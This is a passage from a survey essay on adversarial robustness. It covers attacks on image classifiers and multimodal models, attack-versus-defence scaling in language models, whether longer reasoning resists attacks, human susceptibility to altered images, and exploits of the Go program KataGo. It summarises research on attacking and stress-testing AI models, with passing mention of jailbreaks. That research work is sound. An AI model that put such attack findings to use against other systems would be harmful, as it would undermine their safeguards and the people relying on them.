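Bunzel also measured how much ordinary accuracy the defended models lose. The CIFAR-10 leader was 93.6% accurate on unaltered images, 5.9 points below the best undefended classifier. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models trailed the best undefended one by 13 points on average. Some of that gap comes from their older network designs. When Bunzel compared all the defended ImageNet models with undefended networks of the same design, the average loss was 8.5 points.

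Large language models allow a similar test of scale, with attacks that alter text instead of pixels. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examines whether attackers or defenders benefit more when both have more computation. Many attacks work better when they run for longer, so a comparison that holds the attacker's effort fixed can make a defence look better than it is. In the experiments, larger models were not consistently more robust unless they had adversarial training. When the computation used for that training doubled, an attacker needed less than twice as much computation as before to keep the same success rate, which gave attackers the advantage. But adversarial training worked better on larger models, so defenders could eventually gain the advantage.

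Attackers of image models have a further advantage, because defending takes more computation than attacking. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step, and the defender has to do this for every training image. The attack by Jia and colleagues alters a picture in only 300 steps, using five existing encoders.

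### Does longer reasoning help?

Many recent models can use extra computation to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer a question. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this protects models from attacks. The team attacked two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and let them reason for different lengths of time. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks and no instructions about the type of attack.

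Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning made models more robust against a variety of attacks. In many cases, the attacker's success rate approached zero as reasoning increased. They also found important exceptions, including settings where more reasoning did not make the models more reliable. Search had a similar effect in Go, where more visits made KataGo harder to beat but did not make it safe.

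A later paper, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), found the same benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when the intermediate reasoning was exposed, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This matters particularly for open models, because whoever runs one can read everything it writes.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and that model size does not explain the difference. It proposes that reasoning helps only if the attacked input resembles the model's training data. The model can then recognise the parts of the input, and more reasoning helps it apply its instructions to them. On this account, adversarial training and longer reasoning work best together.

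The explanation fits cases where an altered photograph misleads a vision encoder. The language model can check its reasoning for contradictions, but it can't recover details that the encoder has replaced with those of another scene. None of the image-attack studies above varied how long the victim model reasoned, so they do not test the explanation directly.

### Photographs that fooled older classifiers

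Models also used to fail on some unaltered photographs, but most of those failures have disappeared. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a test set of ordinary pictures chosen because a classifier got them wrong. Choosing pictures this way excluded many that a classifier could get right through a simple shortcut, such as recognizing a typical background.

*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes how researchers selected the pictures. They collected photographs that people had uploaded and tagged, then ran them through ResNet-50, a standard classifier of the time. They discarded every picture that the network labelled correctly or got wrong with low confidence. After removing by hand any pictures with several objects, they kept 7,500 photographs in 200 categories. These pictures are blind spots in the sense used for Go, because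 the network was confidently wrong about them.

ResNet-50's accuracy was near zero by design, but other classifiers did almost as badly. DenseNet-121, which has a different architecture but was trained on the same data, scored about 2%, so the failures were not unique to ResNet-50.

Accuracy on ImageNet-A then rose quickly. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, scored 77.1% in 2021. Google's CoCa, which learned from billions of pictures, reached 90.2% in 2022. Neither model trained on ImageNet-A, which is only for testing, but their training pictures may have included some of the same photographs. Developers of the leading multimodal models of 2026 do not appear to report ImageNet-A scores.

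The improvement came from ordinary training on more varied data, without anyone searching for and repairing these blind spots. This contradicts the simplest form of the claim that a strong system's gaps remain as it becomes more capable. But deliberate attacks still work on the same networks. The version of CLIP that scored 77.1% is the vision encoder in several LLaVA models, and Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded in 88.5% of cases against one of them, LLaVA-1.6-7B.

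ImageNet-A does not show that all natural blind spots disappear, because it only tests later models on a set of pictures that fooled models in 2019. A model can learn to handle every picture in that set and still have other weaknesses, which only a new search would find.

### Easy questions that still catch the best models

In a new search for blind spots, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote the 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, which most people should find easy. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

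The researchers began by collecting elementary mistakes that users had posted online, which they used to decide what kinds of question to ask. They wrote the first questions in May and June 2026 and published the results in November.

The questions form 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variations. The top scorer, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

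Part of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. People would also score lower under the stricter rule, since some people sometimes miss even questions that most people can answer.

The way the researchers selected the questions also affects the scores. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The five were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Google's Gemini 3.1, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. The failure also had to look absurd for such a capable system. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general.

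The selection resembles that of ImageNet-A but was much less strict. One error by one model was enough for an item to be included, whereas ImageNet-A kept only pictures that ResNet-50 got confidently wrong. High scores a few months later are therefore a smaller achievement than the rise in scores on ImageNet-A.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less with these questions than with text and symbols, which suggests that many of the errors occur before the reasoning begins. The models made these errors on pictures that nobody had altered to fool them.

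*HumanSightBench* has 2,876 short questions covering seven kinds of visual task, including reading text, counting and following objects. Its designers established that people find the questions easy and did not select them based on how models performed. The models still showed consistent weaknesses, so the visual errors in Humanity's First Exam are unlikely to come only from how that exam's questions were selected.

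## Do the same images mislead people?

Calling a machine's errors alien implies that people don't make the same ones. Researchers have tested this by showing people images altered to fool neural networks.

The tests need a careful definition of a mistake. If an adversarial example is defined as an image that fools a model but not a person, then people can never be fooled by one. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) instead count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label that people gave the original picture. They keep the changes small enough that people with unlimited viewing time generally still give that label.

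They also explain why the answer matters for defence. If people resist these attacks, then resistance is possible, and engineers can look for the mechanism in the brain. If people don't, designers may do better to build systems that stay secure even when an attacker fools the systems' image recognition.

### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues altered each picture to fool ten networks at once, which makes an attack more likely to transfer. They also gave the networks an extra layer that imitates the eye by blurring the parts of a picture far from the centre of gaze. The budget was 32/255, four times the usual one for CIFAR-10 classifiers, so people could see that the picture had been altered.

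The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns. They then chose between two answers, such as cat or dog. People make some mistakes on unaltered pictures under these conditions, which makes small effects easier to measure.

Altered pictures might be harder to recognise simply because they are messier. To test this, the researchers also turned each alteration upside down before adding it to the picture. A flipped alteration has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the picture. Flipped alterations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes with the unflipped alterations than with the flipped ones.

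*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. Each group in its first experiment has the same number of participants as the corresponding group in the 2018 study, so this is probably the same data and not a replication. By comparison, the attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against the two test networks, which the researchers had not used to create them.

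In another condition, both answers were wrong. Participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. More than half the time, they chose the answer the image had been altered towards.

Elsayed and colleagues suggest two reasons why people with more time were generally not fooled. The visual cortex has many feedback connections, whereas these networks pass information in only one direction. Feedback may make people more robust once it has time to work, or people may still be vulnerable to attacks that researchers can't find using one-way networks. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

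### Choosing between two nearly identical pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the changes to between 2 and 16 brightness levels, sizes common in attacks on networks. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments.

In one experiment, participants saw two copies of the same photograph, such as an omelette, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks they had to pick the copy that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Their choices changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the more distorted picture.

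With changes of two brightness levels, people chose the copy that the networks favoured on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that was not used to create the attack chose that copy on 85.3% of trials. If a viewer either responds to the alteration or guesses on each trial, people responded on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%. Across all the sizes of change, the average bias in the three experiments was between 3 and 7 percentage points.

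With so many participants, even a bias this small is unlikely to be chance. But participants were comparing pictures, and they could show this bias without believing that the omelette was a cat. When they had to classify a single altered picture, they made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16 levels. People therefore share some of the networks' sensitivity but not their confident errors. People may detect, to some extent, the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found networks can learn from, but give them very little weight.

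Results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. In 2019, Zhou and Firestone argued in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can reliably anticipate how a machine will label images made to fool it, including ones that look like television static. In a reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues found that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. Participants seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. With better controls, agreement fell to near chance. People can also guess a machine's label without seeing the object it names in the image.

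### Why some attacks look meaningful

An attack on an ordinary network usually looks like noise. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) attacked adversarially trained networks with much larger changes than those used in training. The altered pictures instead took on visible features of another class, and people could often see them as that class.

They explain the difference with a simplified problem. Suppose each picture contains one strong clue, worth +1 or −1, that points to the right class 95% of the time. It also contains 10,000 weak clues. Each weak clue is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average shifted only 0.03 towards the right class.

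A single weak clue is almost worthless. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to

1 ÷ √10,000 = 0.01

while the lean stays at 0.03. The average is then on the correct side 99.9% of the time, so ordinary training favours the weak clues over the strong one. An attacker who shifts every clue by 0.06 turns the lean into −0.03, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The same shift barely affects the strong clue, because reversing its sign takes a change of more than 1.

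A network trained against such attacks learns to rely on the strong clue, so an attacker has to change that clue to fool it. In real photographs, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks respond most to features such as edges, which people also use. Changes to those features are therefore meaningful to people too.

The effect also occurs with defences other than adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it with randomised smoothing, which combines a network's answers to many noisy copies of a picture. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that the effect appears in networks with intermediate robustness, but not in weakly or excessively robust ones.

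### Changing what people report seeing

If attacks on robust networks look meaningful, they might also change what people see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* by showing 119 online participants pictures altered to fool either an ordinary ResNet-50 or one of three adversarially trained versions. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose among nine kinds of animal.

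The budget limited the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 150,528 numbers, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The researchers used lengths of up to 30 for their main results. Spread evenly over the picture, that is a change of

30 ÷ √150,528 × 255 ≈ 20 brightness levels

Two photographs chosen at random are typically about 130 apart. Random changes of up to 30 don't stop people from recognising the object.

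When the most effective adversarially trained network guided the changes to the pictures, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size guided by the ordinary network had almost no effect. In follow-up tests, varying the display time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

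These effects are far larger than a 52% choice rate, but they are less clearly errors. If most people see a frog in an altered photograph of a dog, it may have become a picture of a frog. Gaziv and colleagues treat the effect as a weakness in human vision because the altered picture is still much closer to the original than to a typical other photograph. But people saw each picture for less than a second, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would still recognise the dog if they could study the picture, which is the standard Elsayed and colleagues set.

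People also saw larger changes, up to 20 times as long as one that made GoogLeNet mislabel a photograph. That change moved every number by one brightness level and had a length of 1.5. But to be disrupted as much as an adversarially trained network of the same kind as the guide, people typically needed a change only about twice as large.

All four guide networks had the same design and differed only in how robustly the researchers trained them. Vulnerability to noise-like attacks that don't affect people must therefore come partly from ordinary training, and isn't an unavoidable feature of machine vision. Adversarially trained networks can still be fooled, but by changes that people also respond to. This may be one reason the estimated human ceiling on accuracy under attack is only about 90%.

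### Where robust networks and people still disagree

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that robust networks still make errors of their own. They took four adversarially trained classifiers and, for each pair, adjusted the input to an image generator until one network was confident that the picture showed, say, a lion and the other that it showed a race car. They made 1,008 such pictures and showed each one to ten of their 60 participants, who chose between the two labels.

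Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed on a picture, the networks did no better than chance.

The experiment's design fixes the networks' average score at 50%, because the two networks being compared always disagree and each human answer matches exactly one of them. One network could still have matched people's judgements nearly every time while the others did badly. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose judgements followed one network's predictions, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. None of the real networks came close, and each failed to match people's judgements in about half of its comparisons.

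The researchers also tested 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures, so their average was not fixed in this way. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that were more resistant to attack did not agree with people significantly more often. Because the researchers had chosen pictures that made robust networks disagree with each other, these figures don't measure how often robust networks and people disagree about ordinary photographs.

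This result is compatible with the one from Gaziv and colleagues. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of its training photographs. The generated pictures lie outside that region, where the network isn't directly trained on which label is right. A robust network can therefore share some of people's sensitivities and still differ from them about which pictures show a lion and which show a race car.

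Evidence from the brain is also mixed. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared networks with recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. Nine adversarially trained networks were very similar to one another but slightly less similar to the monkeys' brains than ordinary networks were.

### Why nobody knows the human worst case

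None of these experiments attacked people the way researchers attack a network. An attacker can run a frozen copy of a network millions of times, or calculate an attack from its weights. A person gives one answer every second or so, gets tired, and may notice the trick. The circular adversary trained on about a million games of Go, which would take about 114 years of nonstop play against one person at an hour per game.

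Attacks on people therefore have to be built using neural networks and then transferred to people. Access to the target can't explain the whole difference between people and machines, because the network that followed the alterations on 85.3% of trials was also attacked using images built on other networks. But that network was much more similar to those networks than a human brain is, and attacks usually transfer better between similar systems.

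In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022), Guo, Lee and colleagues found a partial way around this problem in monkeys. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's system for recognising objects, and trained a network to predict the responses. They attacked the network, showed the altered pictures to the monkey, and used the new recordings to improve the network before attacking again. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of their smallest changes to the pictures grew 2.7 times. If they had stopped on the second day, they would have greatly underestimated how sensitive the neurons were.

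By the end, the neurons were about a tenth as sensitive as the units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than those in two adversarially trained networks. Their true sensitivity may be higher, because the attacks relied on an imperfect model of the brain. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, have since used nearly imperceptible image changes to drive chosen sites strongly, with much smaller effects on neighbouring sites. Neither experiment tested what the monkeys thought they were seeing, and a large change in activity at a few sites would not necessarily affect that.

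Optical illusions show that human vision makes systematic errors even without such an attack. Two lines of equal length can look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. But Elsayed and colleagues note that illusions generally don't resemble small changes to natural photographs, and that nobody currently makes them by optimising against a viewer. Most illusions also distort a judgement of size, brightness or colour, whereas an attack on a classifier can make it assign almost any label to almost any photograph. So illusions don't show that an attacker could exploit human vision as easily as they could exploit a network.

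The same limit applies to Go. Amateurs can handle the circular groups that KataGo misjudges, so they don't share that weakness. But nobody has trained an adversary against a frozen copy of a human player, so people may have other weaknesses that no opponent has found.

Attacks tailored to individual people are at an early stage. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, had 18 people identify about 500 ambiguous handwritten digits each, and trained a separate network to imitate each person. They then created digits to make one member of a pair see, for example, a 3 and the other a 7. The new digits split pairs between the two intended answers about 3 percentage points more often than the first set did. Among those splits, each person gave the answer intended for them about 12 points more often. These gains are small, and the digits were already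 ambiguous, but the method used only a few hundred answers per person.

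## Do these failures show lasting unevenness or a separate robustness problem?

People who study KataGo's defeats mostly agree about what happened but disagree about what it implies. Writing out each interpretation as an argument makes it easier to see where they differ.

### The argument for lasting unevenness

1. Knowing when an opponent can capture a large group is a basic skill in Go. Beginners learn it, yet KataGo gets it wrong when the group forms a ring.
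2. Programs that different teams built and trained separately make the same mistake, so it is not an accident of one training run.
3. The mistake survives in programs far stronger than any person, and it returns in new forms after developers train against it.
4. A gap in a basic skill that survives both great strength and targeted repair will probably survive further gains in capability.
5. Strong systems will therefore keep gaps in ability that people do not have.

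Experiments support the first three steps fairly well. According to Tseng and colleagues, the programs fail to represent a shape that amateurs easily learn, even after adversarial training on many games decided by it. A person can explain the danger to a novice in a few words, but KataGo can learn about it only from more games.

Most of the dispute is about step 4, a prediction that extrapolates from one kind of mistake in one family of programs to strong systems in general.

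Step 1 is also open to challenge. KataGo judges large groups correctly in nearly every game. One could describe its rare failures as evidence that it lacks a basic skill, or as exceptions to a skill it has. Both descriptions fit the behaviour, but the first makes the gap sound much wider.

### The argument for a separate problem

1. Perfect play is out of reach in a game as hard as Go, so some line of play will beat any fixed program that people can build.
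2. A trained attacker looks for that line, however rare the positions along it are.
3. Ratings and accuracy scores average over the situations a system usually meets. They were never a measure of how it does in the worst ones.
4. A successful attack is therefore what anyone should expect, whatever the system's abilities.
5. So exploits measure resistance to attack, which is a different property from capability.

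Wang and colleagues accepted step 1 before they began. They knew that KataGo must have weak spots, but not how hard these would be to find. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) gives a small example of step 3 from a card game, Legends of Code and Magic. Agents closely matched in direct play scored 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The size of the gap is uncertain because each agent faced only one such training run.

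Step 4 is the weak one. The earlier steps guarantee that a winning line exists, but they don't imply that an amateur could have defended against it. Most people would probably also have lost to an exact solver that beats KataGo by half a point in a composed endgame, but someone who had played for a few months might have saved the ring that the circular adversary captures. A theory that predicts both defeats equally well doesn't explain the most surprising thing about the second, which is that an amateur might have avoided it.

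Two of the definitions that Tseng and colleagues propose help separate these issues. Human-robustness is the closest to the unevenness argument. A program is not human-robust if an observer who knows everything about the game could hand individual decisions to a person of ordinary skill, and that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result than the program. The observer chooses when to hand over a decision because the person would otherwise need to foresee the trap. The word "intentionally" excludes habits that help only by luck, such as some beginners' habit of rushing to capture stones that are already dead. This can stop an adversary from using those stones later, but beginners give up the habit as they improve.

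Training-compute robustness is part of the argument that robustness is a separate problem. It is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of its games against a victim while using no more computation per move than the victim. Researchers can only put an upper limit on it, because an undiscovered attack may need less computation. If the chosen share is half, the limit can't exceed the computation used to train the victim, since a second program trained in the same way would win half the games.

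Tseng and colleagues estimate that the final victim of their nine rounds takes more compute to attack than Latest, unless someone finds a more efficient method. But it still isn't human-robust, so a program can improve by one standard while failing the other.

### Five questions for each failure

Both arguments predict that attacks will succeed, so another high win rate can't decide between them. Five other questions are more useful:

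- **Does the failure occur without an attacker?** If it does, an attacker's optimisation can't be its cause.
- **Do other systems share it?** A shared failure suggests a common cause in the data or the training method. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because attacks on images also transfer between networks.
- **Does it shrink as capability grows?** If ordinary progress removes a failure, it was a gap, but not a lasting one. If the failure survives, both arguments can claim the result.
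- **What does repair cost?** A gap in knowledge should close once the system has learned the missing idea. A general weakness to attack should reappear somewhere else.
- **Would people fail if an attacker had equal access to them?** If so, the failure would not set machines apart from people.

The table applies these questions to five cases.

| Failure | Without an attacker? | In other systems? | Shrinks with capability? | Repair | People under equal access? |
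|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing trick | Random moves near the edge can trigger it | In an earlier KataGo network; other programs untested | Yes, gone at 32 visits | One hand-written rule | Untested |
| Circular groups | Yes in test positions, but such rings arise in under 0.1% of ordinary games | Yes, in every independently built program that Wu tested | Partly, with much more search | Thousands of GPU-days, and new ring attacks still work | Amateurs can stop the known attacks; others unknown |
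| Gift attack | The network misjudges the shape, but it is usually harmless | In older KataGo networks; other programs untested | Yes, fades beyond about 1,024 visits | Extra training positions stop the known version | Amateurs can stop the known attack; others unknown |
| Pixel changes | Related errors occur in random noise | Yes, including commercial models | Little without adversarial training | Costs ordinary accuracy and remains incomplete | Small changes sway people slightly; full test impossible |
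| ImageNet-A | Yes, the photographs are unaltered | Yes | Yes, accuracy rose from near zero to 90% in three years | None aimed at these pictures | People supplied the original tags |

### Where the cases split

The best evidence that robustness is a separate problem comes from comparing ImageNet-A with deliberate pixel changes. CLIP recognises most of the ImageNet-A photographs, which fooled older classifiers, but these changes still fool a multimodal model from a family that uses CLIP to read images. If exploits only revealed gaps in what a system had learned, the two kinds of failure should have declined together.

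Someone who believes the unevenness is lasting can answer that ImageNet-A records the gaps of 2019, and that researchers searching in 2026 found new easy questions that leading models sometimes missed. But the best models missed very few of those questions on a single try, and that is much milder unevenness than losing at Go to a novice-level program.

KataGo's errors in judging circular groups suggest a gap in its learning. It makes them even in positions that no attacker chose, and ordinary training did not remove them.

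For the gift attack, the answer depends on whether "the system" means KataGo's network alone or the network combined with search. The network does have a gap, but a longer search compensates for it, so anyone who can run that search has little reason to worry about it.

The passing trick is poor evidence for either lasting unevenness or a separate robustness problem. Near-random play can trigger it, so finding it doesn't take an optimising attacker. A single rule also stops it, so it isn't a lasting gap in the program's play.

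Another year of adversarial training did not make KataGo impractical to exploit. After KataGo's first repairs, Wang and colleagues needed more computation for each point of win rate than in the original attack, and they thought that much more adversarial training might raise the computation needed beyond what was practical. But Tseng and colleagues' attack on the May 2024 network won more often than Wang and colleagues' attack on the first repaired version, after about a quarter as much further training.

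Repair also usually makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary inputs, whereas KataGo's main networks kept improving. Calling robustness a "separate" problem can therefore mean that it competes with ordinary performance, as it often does in image classification, or only that improving one doesn't also improve the other.

### What equal access to a person would mean

Commenters on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* imagined a test that nobody can run. One supposed that a program could query a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times and train an attack on it. If a person then used the attack to win against the real Carlsen, the commenter thought it would be borderline whether that counted as beating him.

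According to the explainer, such a search would indeed find flaws in Carlsen's play, but probably only another top grandmaster could use them. KataGo is different because a generally weak player can exploit it. The explainer includes one exception, which is that nobody should say the program beat Carlsen if it found two silly opening moves that somehow made him play at random.

Both sides accept that people have weaknesses. The more important disagreement is over whether a human champion's worst errors would look as foolish to an amateur as KataGo's do. If they would, the comparison with people no longer supports lasting unevenness. KataGo's errors are of a different kind if the champion's would still look like hard problems to an amateur.

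Equal access would also mean erasing the champion's memory after every game. A person who lost a large ring of stones would look for the reason and probably not lose many more that way, whereas KataGo repeats the mistake until someone retrains it. People may start with as many weak points as these programs but correct them faster. Their advantage over KataGo would then be in learning rather than in what they know at the outset.

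### What the researchers conclude

Low capability can't be the general explanation for these failures. It might explain why the simulated robots in Gleave's earlier experiments were vulnerable, but KataGo was vulnerable too, despite playing Go at a superhuman level. Wang and colleagues, including Gleave, concluded that "capabilities are not enough" and that making systems robust will take a dedicated effort.

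That is close to the view that robustness is a separate problem, but the same group also supplies the main premise of the case for lasting unevenness, that the programs fail to represent something amateurs easily learn. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the shared weakness comes from AlphaZero-style training or from deep learning more generally. If deep learning is the cause, the weakness is both a robustness problem and a sign of what these networks learn badly.

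Wu emphasizes scarce data. On this account, the gap is real, but the right examples can close most of it, so the explanation doesn't fit either reading neatly. Scarce data explains well why the error appeared, but less well why it outlasted nine rounds of training against ring attacks.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another member of Wang's team, goes further in Asia Business Daily's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, suggesting that the flaw may point to a fundamental defect in deep learning, because AI understands only particular situations from past data and can't generalise as people do. That claim is hard to accept in full, because most games of Go soon reach positions that have never occurred before, and KataGo plays them better than anyone. The victims in the nine-round experiment also became better at resisting an attack they had not trained against. The evidence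 fits a narrower claim, that the programs generalise well in most of the game but badly from one kind of ring to another.

*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) groups the Go result with chess problems that people can reason out but that are difficult for superhuman programs. It uses a simplified laboratory version of freestyle chess, in which people and programs play together, to test whether a team can benefit from differences between its members. Programs that imitate human players stand in for the people. If a weaker player can improve a stronger program's decisions, the program has gaps that matter even when no one is trying to exploit them.

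### Uneven compared with whom?

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". A system looks jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from those of people. People's abilities are uneven too, even when averaged over a large group. But the proposed index uses people as the baseline, so a model with exactly the human pattern would count as smooth.

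Which player counts as jagged depends on the baseline. Measured against KataGo, people would be the jagged ones, because they are far worse at almost every part of Go but better at judging large rings. Under either baseline, an amateur can see the danger to a ring and KataGo can't. But calling this a defect in KataGo assumes that human ability sets the standard for what is easy.

The index also depends on how many tasks one lists. Suppose a program scores the maximum of 3 on every Go skill except judging rings, where it scores −1. If there are four skills in all, the scores are 3, 3, 3 and −1, and their standard deviation is

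√[(1² + 1² + 1² + 3²) ÷ 4] ≈ 1.73

If the index covers 99 other skills instead of three, it falls to about 0.40, though the program plays exactly as before. An index like this can show that a blind spot exists, but we can learn very little from it about how much the blind spot could hurt the program against an opponent who knows about it.

Morris and colleagues describe a hypothetical model with a peak in offensive hacking and a valley in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to give out information it was trained to suppress. This treats robustness as one more ability in the profile, so a strong system that is easy to attack is uneven by definition. That would settle much of the dispute, but the index needs an average human score for every task, and no such score exists for resisting an attacker who has a frozen copy of one's brain.

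### Are these programs superhuman?

Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, recall that Lee Sedol once called Go programs an "entity that cannot be defeated". Their title still uses "superhuman" without qualification. A year later, Gleave told Scientific American, for its article *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, that the team had begun to write "typically superhuman". In the same article, Wu says that strong Go programs are superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

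Others want to stop calling Go programs superhuman. In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus takes Pelrine's wins as a sign that supposedly superhuman intelligence isn't always what people think, even in a limited domain. According to the explainer's title, no Go program is superhuman.

An earlier version of that title drew a different complaint because it called Go "unsolved". In game theory, a game is solved when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, which nobody has done for Go or chess. The author replied that people in AI often call chess solved when they mean only that programs play it better than people, but renamed the post anyway. One critic had also argued that the flaw was specific to KataGo, but withdrew the objection after a member of the research team explained that other Go programs share the flaw.

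There is still a strong case for calling KataGo superhuman in ordinary play. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo started the deciding game of the July match with a two-stone handicap, which gave him an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning. He won by 11.5 points, so KataGo had made up 7 points against the world's best player.

Human-robustness is a stricter standard, which Tseng and colleagues describe as being consistently superhuman. Taken literally, it might also exclude human champions, since a champion under time pressure can overlook a simple capture that an amateur would have seen. But an opponent can't cause such a lapse at will, whereas the attacks on KataGo work in game after game.

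"Superhuman on average" is therefore an accurate and useful description of KataGo. A user can rely on it to analyse almost any position in a finished game, though someone betting on it against strangers also needs to know how it performs in the worst case.

### Did KataGo learn the wrong concept?

The explainer's author had been "utterly certain" that strong Go programs understood liberties and living groups, because Go has few concepts and these are among the most basic. KataGo had instead learned something very similar to these concepts that worked in normal games. The author sees this as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that some concepts describe the world so well that any capable learner will arrive at them.

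In one commenter's more exact version of the hypothesis, a few of the concepts a learner could form act as attractors, so a learner that comes close to one will end up learning it exactly. People who learn what a tree is, for example, don't settle on a slightly different idea that fits almost every tree. KataGo appears to have settled on this kind of near match for liberties. Its concept agrees with the real one almost everywhere, but a far weaker player can use the difference to win, so the commenter considers it serious evidence against the hypothesis.

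Another commenter replied that a network could learn either of two simple concepts in Go, the plain count of a group's liberties or a running total that is wrong for groups that form rings. The plain count is mathematically more elegant, but the running total is easier to compute. Since the two almost never differ in ordinary games, a small difference in how easy they are to learn could determine which one the network learns.

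This reply preserves a weaker form of the hypothesis. Learners may still converge on the simplest concept that fits their experience, but which concept is simplest depends on the learner and the examples it sees. A human beginner at Go has years of experience with fences, loops and counting each thing only once. KataGo started training without that experience, so there is no reason to expect the same concept to be equally simple for both.

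According to a further reply, the adversary's discovery is itself a sign of shared concepts, because people can describe the attack in terms of living groups and races to capture. The adversary might instead have won through a series of slightly odd moves with no plan that anyone could name, which is roughly how an ordinary pixel attack looks to people. People usually learn nothing from an image altered this way, whereas Pelrine studied the ring attack and then used it unaided. KataGo's error therefore lies close to a human concept, and some of the patterns that image networks use apparently do not.

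The author hoped that later research would show whether KataGo had one or two faulty concepts or an endless supply of errors. Work since then suggests something in between. Most of the reliable attacks that Tseng and colleagues found were new versions of the ring attack, which points to one concept that is very hard for the programs to learn correctly. The gift attack shows that they have trouble with at least one other concept.

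### Does a narrow program tell us anything about broader ones?

One could reasonably object that we can learn little about the leading multimodal models from a weakness in KataGo. KataGo learned a single game by playing against itself. The multimodal models learn from enormous collections of human-made text and pictures, which include far more of the situations that people find easy. A user can also explain a mistake to these models in words.

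Wang and colleagues, by contrast, chose to attack KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was far better than people at Go and had trained in a game where each side tries to beat the other, while language models at the time were still worse than people at many tasks. They reasoned that if KataGo could be exploited, many other systems probably could be too. But they also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and suggest attacking strong systems in other games to find out.

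*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents in a fighting game. Some had trained against populations of opponents, which is one defence researchers have proposed for Go. These agents were generally harder to exploit than one trained with a single-player method. But a new opponent trained to exploit them eventually won more than half its games against every kind, and people could beat them fairly consistently by blocking and kicking low at the right moment.

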